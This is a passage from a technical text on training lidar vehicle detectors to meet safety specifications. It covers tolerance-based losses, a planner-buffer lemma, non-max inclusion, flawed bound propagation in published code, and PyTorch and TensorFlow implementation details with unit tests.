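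The planner buffer sets the bound on the box error because it has to cover any part of a vehicle that extends beyond its box. A missed vehicle is worse because a buffer cannot compensate for a missing box. When a vehicle is farther away, the car has time to correct a mistake in later scans.

The specification does not limit false alarms in the critical area. Cheng notes in a footnote that for driver-assistance systems that brake automatically, false alarms may be more dangerous than missed vehicles. An attentive driver can still react to a vehicle the system misses, but can do little about a sudden emergency stop on a clear motorway with another car close behind. The specification therefore suits a particular kind of vehicle, and engineers need to reconsider which error does more harm before applying it to another.

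The necessary size of the critical area depends on speed. Cheng used 30 by 30 metres in his trial. Gauerhof and colleagues assume comfortable braking of about 20 km/h per second for their pedestrian crossing. At that rate, and with one second for the system to react, a car can stop within 30 metres from just under 50 km/h. At motorway speeds, it would need far more than 30 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle.

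### A separate head for the critical area

If one set of output layers served both parts of the specification, training it harder on nearby vehicles could make it worse at distant ones. Cheng therefore uses two output heads on one backbone. He freezes the backbone's weights and trains one head for the critical area with the new loss. The other head supplies the predictions for the remaining cells, so the retraining doesn't change the detector's performance there.

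If ξ applies to the backbone's features, freezing the backbone also prevents training from reducing the loss just by shrinking those features, as it could in the lane-centre method. The problem remains if the perturbation enters at a later, trainable layer.

However, the critical head can use only the information that the backbone already extracts. If the features of a parked car and a hedge are nearly the same in some scan, no set of weights in the head can separate them reliably, and the loss for that scan stays above zero. Yang and colleagues report that PIXOR generally fails where a vehicle returns no lidar points. A car only 10 metres away may be invisible to the sensor if it is behind a van. If such a car is labelled, the detector can satisfy the specification on that training scan only by memorising the surroundings.

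### What the loss requires of each cell

The loss for the critical head is label-dependent, because an empty cell has no correct box. It is zero under these conditions:

| Label of the cell | Probability p | Six geometry outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | At least τ | Each within its tolerance Δ of the label |
| No vehicle | Below τ | No condition |

When an output violates its condition, the loss grows with the output's distance from the permitted range. For example, with a class threshold τ of 0.5, a cell containing a vehicle adds no classification loss if its predicted probability is 0.8, but at 0.3 it is 0.2 below the threshold. An empty cell meets its condition at 0.3, but at 0.7 it is 0.2 above the threshold.

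This has a similar effect to the focal loss. A single car covers fewer than 1 per cent of the 5,625 cells in a 75-by-75 critical area. Most of the empty cells soon fall below τ and stop influencing the weights, so training focuses on the cells that the network still gets wrong. But the flat region also gives no gradient for improving cells that are already below τ. The loss treats a vehicle cell at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99, although a small change in the scan could push the first below the threshold.

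The test with perturbed features adds the missing margin. As in the lane-centre method, Cheng uses bound propagation to compute lower and upper limits for each output, then applies the conditions to those limits. For a vehicle cell, the lower limit of the probability must reach τ, and both limits of each geometry output must lie within the tolerance. For an empty cell, the upper limit of the probability must stay below τ. If τ is 0.5, a vehicle cell with a probability of 0.51 passes only if no permitted change to the features can take that probability below 0.5.

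The rule for empty cells goes beyond the specification, which forbids only missed vehicles. Without that rule, a head that reported a vehicle in every cell would meet the specification, but the car would never move. The rule for vehicle cells is also stricter than necessary, because the loss requires a correct box from every cell with a vehicle label, when one per vehicle would be enough. This redundancy helps at the edge of the critical area. If only the rear of a lorry is inside, a single cell there with zero loss gives a box for the whole lorry.

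### From tolerances to a planner buffer

The tolerances apply to six separate numbers, but the planner needs a distance around a box. Cheng gives a lemma that converts the tolerances into the buffer the predicted box needs to contain the labelled one.

Suppose a cell has zero loss and predicts a box of length l and width w. The labelled box can still extend beyond it in several ways:

1. Its centre may lie elsewhere. If dx and dy may each be wrong by Δₚ, the two centres are at most √2 · Δₚ apart.
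2. It may be larger. If the logarithms have base 10 and may be wrong by Δₛ, the labelled length is at most 10^Δₛ · l, and the labelled width at most 10^Δₛ · w.
3. It may point in another direction, up to an angle φ away. A rectangle of length a and width b, turned by φ, extends over a · cos φ + b · sin φ lengthwise and a · sin φ + b · cos φ across.

Combining the size and the angle gives the extra distance at each end and on each side:

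d_length = ½ · [10^Δₛ · (l · cos φ + w · sin φ) − l]

d_width = ½ · [10^Δₛ · (l · sin φ + w · cos φ) − w]

The factor ½ arises because the extra length divides equally between front and rear, and the extra width between left and right. The centre can shift in any direction, so the planner must add the full √2 · Δₚ on every side. If it keeps a margin of at least √2 · Δₚ + d_length at the ends and √2 · Δₚ + d_width at the sides, the area it avoids contains the whole labelled box.

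Take a predicted box of 6 by 2.5 metres, a position tolerance of 0.1 metres, a log-size tolerance of 0.01 and an angle bound of 10 degrees. The position contributes √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14 metres. The size tolerance allows the labelled box to be 10^0.01 = 1.023 times as large, which is 2.3 per cent. After the turn, its lengthwise extent is

1.023 × (6 × 0.985 + 2.5 × 0.174) ≈ 6.49 metres

This is 0.49 metres more than the predicted length, or about 0.25 metres at each end. Across the vehicle the extent is

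1.023 × (6 × 0.174 + 2.5 × 0.985) ≈ 3.59 metres

which is 1.09 metres more than the predicted width, or about 0.54 metres on each side.

Most of the sideways distance comes from the angle, because the far end of a long vehicle swings out when the heading is wrong. The loss does not limit the angle itself. It limits the errors of cos θ and sin θ, and if each may be wrong by Δ, the heading can be wrong by at most arcsin(√2 · Δ). A bound of 10 degrees thus corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.12 on each. With a tolerance of 0.01 the heading error is at most 0.8 degrees, and the buffer for the same vehicle is much smaller:

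| Distance needed, in metres | Heading within 10° | Heading within 0.8° |
|---|---|---|
| For the position, on every side | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| For size and angle, at each end | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| For size and angle, on each side | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Total at front and rear | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Total at left and right | 0.68 | 0.21 |

A planner with a buffer of 30 centimetres on all sides could rely on the second set of tolerances but not on the first. Engineers can therefore use the lemma in reverse, starting from the planner's buffer and working out which tolerances fit. In this example, tightening the heading tolerance would reduce the required buffer much more than tightening the size tolerance.

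The formulas hold only for moderate angles. A vehicle of these proportions has its greatest lengthwise extent at about 23 degrees, so a larger angle bound would require the maximum over all permitted angles. The effect of a given tolerance also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the labelled box to be only 1 per cent larger.

The calculation assumes that all errors are at their worst together. A predicted box that is slightly too far left may also be slightly too wide, in which case the errors partly cancel. Separate tolerances cannot account for this, but a loss on the corners of the box could. Yang and colleagues tried such a loss without a tolerance. It converts the six outputs into a box and compares its four corners with those of the label. Fine-tuning with this loss after conventional training raised average precision from 74.93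 to 77.16 per cent, whereas using it from the start lowered it to 71.05 per cent. A corner loss with a tolerance might therefore need the same two-stage training.

The lemma applies to the labelled box, so if the labeller cut off the rear 50 centimetres of a van, a zero loss shows only that the buffer covers the rest of the van.

### Replacing non-max suppression

The lemma applies to the box from a single cell, but the planner receives only some of the 45 cells' boxes, those left after non-max suppression. This step picks the box with the highest probability, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain.

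Non-max suppression chooses between boxes by probability alone, and a high probability does not imply an accurate box. Suppose one cell gives a probability of 0.90 and a box that meets all its tolerances, while its neighbour gives 0.95 and a box 80 centimetres too far to the left. Non-max suppression keeps the second box and deletes the first, which was the only box for which the lemma held.

If every cell of the vehicle had zero loss, the deletion would be harmless, because any surviving box for that vehicle would satisfy the lemma. But the loss may not cover every cell. Yang and colleagues leave out cells near the edge of a vehicle during training, because the correct offsets vary widely there, and this raised average precision from 71.10 to 74.54 per cent. They count a cell as part of the vehicle only if it lies within the labelled box shrunk to 0.3 of its size. If that applies to both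 length and width, only about 4 of the 45 cells remain. The others still produce boxes when the detector is in use, and if the tolerance loss leaves them out too, nothing limits their errors. When two vehicles are parked close together, a box that reaches from one into the other can also delete the second vehicle's box.

Cheng replaces this step with non-max inclusion. It also starts from the box with the highest probability, but it enlarges that box to contain the overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. In the example, the final box would cover both the accurate box and the one 80 centimetres to the left, so the accurate prediction could no longer be lost.

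This makes the final box up to 60 per cent wider and up to 30 per cent longer, according to Cheng. At those limits, a car of 4 by 1.8 metres would get a box of 5.2 by 2.9 metres, just over twice the area. If the extra width is split evenly, the box extends 54 centimetres beyond each side of the car, and the planner adds its buffer to that. On a narrow street with parked cars, the planner may treat a passable gap as too narrow. Non-max inclusion can also merge two neighbouring vehicles into one box, which closes the gap between them.

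Standard benchmarks would count the enlarged box as a failed detection even when it completely contains the labelled box, because the IoU of the two boxes is only about 0.48, below the 0.7 that Yang and colleagues require. A developer who compared the two procedures by average precision would therefore choose non-max suppression.

Much of the enlargement occurs because the cells of one vehicle predict different boxes. When all these boxes are close to the label, including them adds little. Tighter tolerances should therefore reduce both the enlargement from non-max inclusion and the buffer, provided that the loss covers every cell whose box is included.

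### The trial on KITTI

Cheng presented the method at SAFECOMP 2020, a conference on the safety and reliability of computer systems, with a trial on KITTI that started from an open-source version of PIXOR. Huang and Liu, in *Bird's Eye View Object Detection Algorithm for self-driving Cars*, describe this code as an ongoing attempt to implement the detector for the University of Toronto's self-driving team, so the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured may not apply to it.

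The critical area of 30 by 30 metres covers 75 by 75 cells, or 16 per cent of PIXOR's output grid. Cheng set the tolerance to 0.01 and the perturbation bound ξ to 0.001. The tolerance may not mean one centimetre, because Yang and colleagues rescale the six geometry labels before training so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the trial kept this step, 0.01 is a hundredth of each output's standard deviation, and an engineer would have to convert it back into metres before using it in the lemma.

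For some models, the robust loss (the loss calculated with perturbed features) was already zero before retraining, so the new loss could not improve them further. The trial therefore shows that the loss runs on a real detector and that conventional training can sometimes satisfy the conditions as the code checks them, but it does not show that the loss improves a detector.

A zero loss could be easy to reach for two reasons. If a scan has no vehicles in the critical area, its loss is zero whenever all probabilities stay below τ, regardless of the geometry outputs. A network can also memorise its training scans, which are the only scans on which the specification requires evidence. A more informative trial would start with models whose robust loss is clearly above zero, train half of them further with the conventional loss and the other half with the new one, and then count missed vehicles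 and insufficient buffers in scans new to both groups.

Such a trial would still not show whether the car avoids more collisions. *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) later tested different spatial requirements on another driving dataset, nuScenes, and in a simulation where the detector's output affected how the car drove.

### Errors in the calculated limits

The zero values in the trial are weaker evidence than they appear, because the published code does not calculate valid limits. Cheng prints the PyTorch code for PIXOR's header, which has four layers followed by two final layers, one for the probability and one for the geometry. The code calculates lower and upper limits for every feature that enters the final layers. It then runs each final layer twice, once on all the lower limits and once on all the upper limits, and treats the two results as the limits of the output.

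This works only if no weight is negative. Take a final layer with one feature v between 0.9 and 1.1, a weight of −2 and an added constant of 2. The layer calculates −2v + 2:

- The lower limit of the feature, 0.9, gives 0.2, which the code records as the lower limit of the output.
- The upper limit, 1.1, gives −0.2, which the code records as the upper limit.

The lower and upper limits have swapped. After this number is converted into a probability, the supposed lower limit is 0.55 and the supposed upper limit is 0.45. If a vehicle is present and the loss checks only the lower limit against a threshold of 0.5, the cell passes. But a permitted change to the feature can reduce the cell's probability to 0.45, which causes the detector to miss the vehicle.

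With a single weight, checking both results would catch the mistake, because they are still the two ends of the true range. This no longer helps with more than one feature. For example, if the output is the first feature minus the second, and both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the lower limits give 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the upper limits give 1.1 − 1.1 = 0. The code therefore computes a range containing only 0, although the output can vary from −0.2, when the first feature is 0.9 and the second is 1.1, to 0.2, when those values are swapped.

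PIXOR's final layers combine far more features. Each output uses 96 features from each of nine neighbouring cells, so it has 864 weights. If every feature entering the layer may change by 0.001, the output can change by up to 0.001 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An average absolute weight of 0.012 would be enough to exceed the tolerance of 0.01, even if the prediction matched its label exactly. The printed calculation keeps the weights' signs, so positive and negative weights largely cancel, and the calculated change can be a small fraction of the true maximum. The models with zero robust loss may therefore have had many cells in which a permitted perturbation could cause a violation.

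The fault is in the code and does not affect the method. The interval arithmetic from the lane-centre network gives valid limits for the same layers with little extra computation. The buffer lemma also still holds for unperturbed scans, because it depends only on the predictions, which an engineer can compare directly with the labels.

A simple test would have revealed the problem. An engineer can change the features at random within ξ, run the final layers and look for outputs outside the calculated limits. A single such output proves the limits wrong, but random changes rarely hit the worst combination of 864 features, so the test can pass even when the limits are wrong. Setting each feature to its upper or lower limit according to the sign of its weight finds the worst combination at once.

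## Writing label-dependent losses in PyTorch and TensorFlow

The vehicle loss in Cheng's 2020 paper depends on the label, applying one rule to cells that contain a vehicle and another to empty cells. To implement such a loss in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, an engineer writes only the loss itself, because the framework records every operation between the weights and the loss and derives the gradient from that record. The engineer has to build the loss from operations that the framework can apply to a whole batch at once.

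### From an if-statement to a mask

The obvious implementation loops over the cells, applying the vehicle rule where the label is 1 and the empty-cell rule otherwise. Cheng trained with batches of 24 scans, each with 5,625 cells in the critical area, so this loop would run 135,000 times per training step.

The if-statement causes a further delay. A graphics processor (GPU) works through a queue of operations that the computer's main processor (CPU) fills in advance. When an if-statement depends on a value that the GPU has not yet calculated, the CPU has to wait for it and the queue empties. *Performance Tuning Guide* (Migacz, 2020) recommends avoiding such statements in PyTorch. NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* gives the example `if tensor.item() > 0`, which can trigger this wait. NVIDIA's *Quick Checklist* also excludes if-statements on GPU values from CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences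 of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead.

The usual replacement calculates both rules for every cell and then chooses between them with a mask, an array of zeros and ones. If x is a cell's loss under the vehicle rule, y its loss under the rule for empty cells, and lb its label, then

loss = lb · x + (1 − lb) · y

Only x remains when the label is 1, and only y when it is 0. The program discards half of its results, but the extra arithmetic adds little time. As Migacz explains, operations on individual elements usually spend most of their time moving data to and from memory, and PyTorch's compiler can merge several of them into one pass.

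An engineer could instead select the vehicle cells with `loss[lb == 1]`. But the size of the result then depends on the data, which again makes the CPU wait for the GPU, according to PyCon DE's *PyTorch and CPU-GPU Synchronizations*.

The formula works only with labels of exactly 0 or 1. Some training recipes change a label of 1 to 0.9. Both rules then apply at once, and the loss is zero only when the probability equals the class threshold τ.

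Inside each rule, the loss needs the distance from a value v to an interval [low, up]:

d(v, low, up) = max(clamp(low − v), clamp(v − up))

Here clamp replaces negative numbers with zero. For the interval from 0 to 3, a value of −4 gives clamped values of 4 and 0, so its distance is 4. A value of 2 gives two zeros, and 4.5 gives 0 and 1.5. At most one clamped value is positive, so adding the two would give the same result as taking the maximum.

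A complete PyTorch version is short:

```python
import torch

def dist(v, low, up):
    return torch.maximum(torch.clamp(low - v, min=0),
                         torch.clamp(v - up, min=0))

def cell_loss(p, geo, lb, geo_lb, delta, tau=0.5):
    x = torch.clamp(tau - p, min=0) + dist(
        geo, geo_lb - delta, geo_lb + delta).sum(dim=-1)
    y = torch.clamp(p - tau, min=0)
    return lb * x + (1 - lb) * y
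```

In TensorFlow, the ReLU function does the work of the clamp:

```python
import tensorflow as tf

def dist(v, low, up):
    return tf.maximum(tf.nn.relu(low - v), tf.nn.relu(v - up))

def cell_loss(p, geo, lb, geo_lb, delta, tau=0.5):
    x = tf.nn.relu(tau - p) + tf.reduce_sum(
        dist(geo, geo_lb - delta, geo_lb + delta), axis=-1)
    y = tf.nn.relu(p - tau)
    return lb * x + (1 - lb) * y
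```

The arrays `p` and `lb` hold one number per cell, and the geometry arrays have an extra last axis for the box outputs. The shapes must match exactly, because both frameworks stretch arrays to fit each other (broadcasting). In TensorFlow's *tf.where*, for example, arrays of shape [4, 1] and [4] combine into a result of shape [4, 4]. If the probabilities have the first shape and the labels the second, the program compares every prediction with every label and reports no error. When the batch contains both kinds of cell, each prediction would have to satisfy both rules, so even a perfect detector would have a loss above zero.

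### A batch of four cells

Suppose the class threshold is 0.5 and the only geometry output is dx, the forward distance to the vehicle's centre, with a tolerance of 0.10 metres. Cells A and B contain a vehicle and have a dx label of 1.20. Cells C and D are empty and have a placeholder dx label of 0.

| Cell | lb | p | Predicted dx | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vehicle, requirement met | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
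| B: vehicle, requirement broken | 1 | 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C: empty, requirement met | 0 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| D: empty, requirement broken | 0 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In cell B, the probability is 0.20 below the threshold and dx is 0.15 above the upper edge of its interval, 1.30, which gives a loss of 0.35. In cell C, the vehicle rule produces a loss of 1.00, of which 0.80 comes from comparing dx with a meaningless placeholder. The mask removes the entire 1.00. The total loss for the batch is 0.55.

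### Differences between the 2020 formulas and the code

Cheng's 2020 paper gives the building blocks of the loss both as formulas and as PyTorch expressions, and the two disagree. In words, he defines the distance as the smallest distance between v and the interval, which is zero for any v inside it. The printed formula is

dist(v, low, up) = min(|v − low|, |v − up|)

This formula gives the distance to the nearer edge of the interval, which is zero only at the edges. With a label of 1.20 and a tolerance of 0.10, a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.10, more than any other value inside the interval, so training would push good predictions away from the label. For the probability of a vehicle cell, the upper edge is infinite and the formula reduces to |p − τ|. With τ = 0.5, a vehicle detected with a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.49, while one missed at 0.3 would have a loss of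 only 0.20.

The PyTorch expression in the same paper, which uses two clamps and a maximum, is correct. Cheng's 2019 paper on lane centres also has a correct formula, with a separate line that sets the error to zero within the tolerance. The 2020 formula probably omits that line by accident.

Another discrepancy concerns empty cells. The written specification requires only that their probability stay below τ, but the printed loss adds the geometry errors in both cases. It would therefore train every empty cell to reproduce the placeholders in the label array. The four-cell batch shows the effect of both mistakes:

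| Cell | Corrected loss | Clamp distance, geometry in every cell | Both formulas as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.20 |

In the middle column, two thirds of the total comes from boxes in cells that contain no vehicle. In the last column, the correctly detected vehicle in cell A has the same loss as the missed one in cell B.

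The corrected loss puts the geometry term inside the vehicle rule only:

loss = lb · [clamp(τ − p) + Σₖ d(oₖ, yₖ − Δₖ, yₖ + Δₖ)] + (1 − lb) · clamp(p − τ)

where oₖ is the k-th geometry output and yₖ its label.

Under the printed formulas, the loss is zero only when every output lies exactly on an edge of its interval. Such outputs would still satisfy the specification, because the edges belong to the intervals, but no real network would produce them. Cheng reports that some conventionally trained models already had zero robust loss at a tolerance of 0.01, so his program probably used the clamp version. It probably also used the mask, because conventional PIXOR training ignores the geometry outputs of empty cells, and those outputs had no reason to lie within 0.01 of a placeholder. This is unconfirmed because he prints the two building blocks but not the assembled loss.

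The printed code for the output head also omits the ReLUs that, according to its comments, follow two of the layers. Without them, these layers and the final layer amount to one weighted sum, so an engineer could calculate exact output limits instead of the wider ones from layer-by-layer interval arithmetic.

### Infinite and undefined values

Multiplying a loss term by a mask value of zero removes the term only if it is finite. Suppose an engineer stores a width of zero in every empty cell and then takes the logarithm of the whole label array. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the distance between the network's output and the label in an empty cell is infinite. The mask multiplies this distance by zero, and in floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity is NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one empty cell makes the loss of the whole batch NaN.

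Both frameworks have a where-operation, which selects values from two arrays instead of multiplying them. With `torch.where(lb == 1, x, y)`, the infinite x in an empty cell never enters the loss. The gradient can still become NaN, because the framework calculates it through both branches. In the branch that was not selected, it multiplies a gradient of zero by the branch's own derivative. For the plain distance, that derivative is 1 or −1, so the result is zero. For a squared distance, the derivative is twice the distance, which is infinite here, and zero times infinity is NaN. The next update then turns the network's weights into NaN too.

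The PyTorch forum thread *Torch backward PowBackward0 causes nan gradient where it shouldn't* describes this case with NaN labels. The user removed the invalid entries after squaring the errors and still got NaN gradients. The problem disappeared without the square. A loss can therefore work with a linear penalty and fail with a quadratic one.

The example in TensorFlow's documentation returns 0 where x is below 1 and 1/x elsewhere. At x = 0 the result is correctly 0, but the gradient is NaN. In *Gradients of torch.where*, a reply on the PyTorch forum, Thomas traces the same effect. In his example, the unselected branch receives a gradient of 0 but returns NaN, and the selected branch returns 1, so their sum is NaN.

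Overflow has the same effect. The example in PyTorch's *Distinguishing between 0 and NaN gradient* selects eˣ for negative x and 1 otherwise, with values of x up to 100. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so eˣ becomes infinite above roughly x = 88, and the gradient there is NaN even though the operation selects the constant. This can also happen when a detector converts its logarithmic size outputs back into metres. Those outputs are untrained in empty cells, and a stray base-10 logarithm of 40 would give a width of 10⁴⁰ metres, which overflows.

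In *Incorrect gradient calculation with torch.where and NaNs*, another forum thread, a contributor calls this a known issue with no simple fix and recommends feeding harmless values into the unused branch. TensorFlow recommends the same, with one where-operation before the dangerous calculation and another after it:

```python
safe_log_w = tf.where(present, log_w, 0.0)
width = tf.where(present, 10.0 ** safe_log_w, 0.0)
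```

For empty cells, the code now calculates 10⁰ = 1, where the derivative is finite, and the second line discards the result. Apple (2025) packages this pattern in a function called `robust_where`, which takes a condition, a calculation for each branch and an optional safe value for each branch.

*BugZoo*, part of TorchLean, a library for machine-checked proofs about neural networks, includes a different way to avoid division by zero, which is to add a small constant to every denominator. This slightly changes valid results, and the program still divides by zero if a denominator equals the negative of that constant. Replacing only the dangerous inputs leaves valid results exact.

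PyTorch also has an array type that marks each element as valid or invalid and can distinguish a zero gradient from an undefined one. PyTorch's tutorial describes this ambiguity as still unresolved for ordinary arrays. PyTorch describes the new type as a prototype whose interface may change.

The simplest protection for labels is to write zeros into the geometry labels of empty cells before calculating any distance. Vehicle cells should keep their original labels, because a labelled vehicle with a width of zero is a labelling mistake, and an infinite loss makes it visible.

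### Averaging over a mostly empty grid

The loss of a batch has to be a single number. Cheng adds up the losses of all cells in the critical area, whereas many programs take the mean. In his trial, up to 20 boxes described a single vehicle. Suppose a car occupies 20 of the 5,625 cells and the detector misses it with a probability of 0.3 in each, for a loss of 0.2 per cell. These losses add up to 4. The mean is 0.2 over the car's cells but 0.0007 over the whole grid.

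The balance between the two rules matters more than the size of the loss. If 1 per cent of the empty cells, 56 of them, have a probability of 0.7, their losses add up to 11.2. These false alarms outweigh the missed car almost three to one, whether the losses are summed or averaged over all cells. Averaging vehicle cells and empty cells separately gives 0.2 for the car and 0.002 for the false alarms.

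Separate means need a safeguard for batches without vehicles, where the program would otherwise divide zero by zero and produce NaN. GluonCV, a library of computer-vision models, divides one of its detection losses by the number of cells assigned to vehicles or other objects, but never by less than 1. When there are no targets, OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.models.losses.smooth_l1_loss* sums the predictions and multiplies the sum by zero. The result still depends formally on the network, so the gradient calculation runs normally, but the result is NaN if any prediction is infinite.

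Dividing by the number of vehicle cells makes the weight of a missed car depend on the rest of the batch. The car counts ten times as much when it is the only vehicle as when it is one of ten of the same size. Long vehicles also count more than short ones because they occupy more cells. Dividing each vehicle's loss by its own number of cells, and the total by a fixed constant, would avoid both effects.

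None of these choices changes which predictions have zero loss, since a violation multiplied by a positive weight is still positive. But they can make the loss from a violation too small to show up in a log. A single violation of 0.2 among the 135,000 cells of a batch gives a mean of 0.0000015, which a training log with four decimal places shows as 0.0000. An engineer who wants to claim zero loss should record the number of violations and the size of the largest one.

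### Slow correction of the worst misses

Inside the tolerance, all gradients are zero. Outside it, the distance for a geometry output has a gradient of 1 or −1, so a box that is off by 5 metres gets a gradient of the same size as one that is off by 5 centimetres. Unlike the gradient of the squared lane-centre loss, this gradient does not shrink near the edge of the tolerance, so a final step can move the prediction inside it.

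The probability behaves differently because the network does not output it directly. The last layer produces a logit, an unlimited number z, and the sigmoid function converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The derivative of the sigmoid output p with respect to the logit is p · (1 − p), so the penalty τ − p for a missed vehicle has a gradient of −p · (1 − p). The gradient of cross-entropy, −ln p, is −(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the two gradients are about −0.01 and −0.99, so the cross-entropy gradient is 100 times larger in magnitude.

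| Probability of the vehicle | Penalty on p | Cross-entropy | Penalty on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The table lists the size of each gradient for τ = 0.5. With a penalty on p, vehicles just below the threshold receive the strongest correction, and those the detector misses completely receive almost none. If training could adjust one logit directly with a learning rate of 0.1, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 1,080 steps with this penalty and about 56 with cross-entropy. Squaring the penalty does not help, because the gradient at p = 0.01 is still about 0.01.

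Confident false alarms have the same problem, and rounding makes it worse. For logits above about 17, a 32-bit sigmoid returns exactly 1 and its calculated derivative is zero, so the false alarm gets no correction from its own cell.

Adam, the optimizer Cheng used for the lane-centre networks, rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, which compensates when all gradients are small. It cannot correct the imbalance between examples in a batch, because each weight receives one combined gradient in which a vehicle at 0.49 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.01.

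The remedy is to place the threshold on the logit. The sigmoid always rises with z, so p ≥ τ is the same condition as z ≥ z_τ, where

z_τ = ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The threshold z_τ is 0 for τ = 0.5 and about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. The penalty for a missed vehicle becomes clamp(z_τ − z), whose gradient is −1 however badly the detector missed it. In the toy calculation, the logit reaches the threshold in 46 steps. The same predictions have zero loss as before. Bound propagation also becomes slightly simpler, because it can stop at the logit.

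The stronger gradient also applies to labelling mistakes. If a labeller marked a vehicle where none exists, the gradient from the penalty on p shrinks towards zero once the network confidently predicts that the cell is empty. The gradient from the penalty on the logit stays at full strength, and the penalty grows without limit, as cross-entropy does.

A logit exactly on the threshold causes a separate problem because its loss is zero under both rules. If an engineer initialises the last layer with zeros and sets τ to 0.5, every cell starts at exactly 0.5 and the classification loss is zero before training begins. Whether any gradient flows there depends on the operation. PyTorch's general rules give a function with this kind of kink the smallest valid slope, which is zero here. But a participant in the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)* read the source files and concluded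 that developers define the slope separately for each operation. An engineer can avoid the problem by requiring vehicle logits to exceed z_τ by a small margin, say 0.1, and empty-cell logits to stay below it by the same margin.

The following function combines the logit threshold, the margin, the safe labels and the separate means:

```python
import math

def detection_loss(z, geo, lb, geo_lb, delta,
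                   tau=0.5, margin=0.1):
    z_tau = math.log(tau / (1 - tau))
    present = (lb == 1).unsqueeze(-1)
    geo_lb = torch.where(present, geo_lb,
                         torch.zeros_like(geo_lb))
    missed = torch.clamp(z_tau + margin - z, min=0)
    ghost = torch.clamp(z - z_tau + margin, min=0)
    box = dist(geo, geo_lb - delta,
               geo_lb + delta).sum(dim=-1)
    n_present = lb.sum().clamp(min=1)
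    n_absent = (1 - lb).sum().clamp(min=1)
    return ((lb * (missed + box)).sum() / n_present
            + ((1 - lb) * ghost).sum() / n_absent)
```

The loss adds logits to errors in metres or other units, so an engineer may have to weight the terms. A missed vehicle with a predicted probability of 0.01 adds about 4.7 to the loss, while a box 15 centimetres outside its tolerance adds only 0.15.

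### Starting from an ordinary loss

As with the lane-centre network, Cheng proposes training the vehicle detector with a conventional loss first and then fine-tuning it with the new one.

The gradients explain why this helps. A network that starts from random weights can remove most of the classification loss by lowering the probability p in every cell, because nearly all cells are empty. Once p is near 0.01 everywhere, the empty cells have no loss left. Only the cells with vehicles still produce a gradient, and with a penalty on p it is a hundredth as large as with cross-entropy. Conventional training raises p above this low level for most vehicles.

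A conventional loss also brings predictions close to their labels, whereas a tolerance loss on its own leaves them where they first enter the interval. When training on other examples changes the shared weights, a prediction in the middle of its interval can shift slightly and stay inside, but one on the edge becomes a violation if it shifts outward at all.

The logit threshold is still needed after pretraining. The vehicles still at p = 0.01 are those that cross-entropy or the focal loss failed to correct, and a penalty on p would give these hardest cases the weakest gradients. During fine-tuning, an engineer can keep a small share of the conventional loss to stop predictions drifting towards the edges of the tolerance. The combined loss no longer reaches zero when the specification holds, so the program has to record the tolerance part separately.

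### Unit tests

A unit test runs one piece of code on a small input with a known answer. These tests take seconds, and each reveals a mistake that can go unnoticed in an ordinary training run. They use a margin of zero.

| Test | Correct result | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Every geometry output equals its label | Geometry loss of 0 | Distance to the nearer edge |
| The four-cell batch, with its probabilities converted to logits | 0.922 | Swapped rules or a wrong mask |
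| The predicted dx in an empty cell rises from 0.9 to 900 | Same loss, and zero gradient for that output | Geometry errors in empty cells |
| An empty cell has a geometry label of minus infinity | Finite loss and gradients | Masking after the calculation |
| The batch contains no vehicles | Finite loss and gradients | Division by zero |
| Ten scans of empty road join the batch | Same loss for the vehicle cells | Mean over all cells |
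| The only vehicle cell has a logit of −20 | Gradient of −1 for that logit | Penalty on the probability |
| A slow loop with if-statements processes the same random batch | Same loss | Unintended broadcasting |

The logits of cells B and D are each 0.847 from the threshold, and cell B's box adds 0.15 to make 0.997. Each rule averages over two cells, so the total is 0.997/2 + 0.847/2 = 0.922. This hand calculation is needed alongside the comparison with the loop because a programmer who misread the specification would probably make the same mistake in both versions.

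PyTorch's `gradcheck` compares the automatic gradient with a numerical estimate, made by changing each input slightly and recalculating the result. Test values should lie well away from the interval edges. At an edge, the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so the numerical estimate can be 0.5 while the automatic gradient is 0 or 1. Passing the check shows only that the gradient matches the code, so the faulty printed distance would also pass. PyTorch's anomaly detection can identify the operation that produced a NaN gradient. Migacz advises switching both tools off for regular training because they slow it down.

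A loss with bound propagation also needs tests for its limits. When the perturbation bound ξ is zero, the lower and upper limits should both equal the prediction. Cheng's output head computes faulty limits but still passes this test, because identical lower and upper inputs give identical outputs whatever the signs of the weights. A second test should use a layer with a negative weight, such as one that subtracts one feature from another. If both features lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the limits must be −0.2 and 0.2.

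## Pedestrian path prediction with a heavier penalty beyond a threshold

A car needs time to brake, so its planner needs a pedestrian's likely position a second or two ahead, as well as the current position from the detector. Path prediction estimates a pedestrian's next positions from the most recent ones. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) trained a path predictor with a loss that gives extra weight to errors beyond a threshold.

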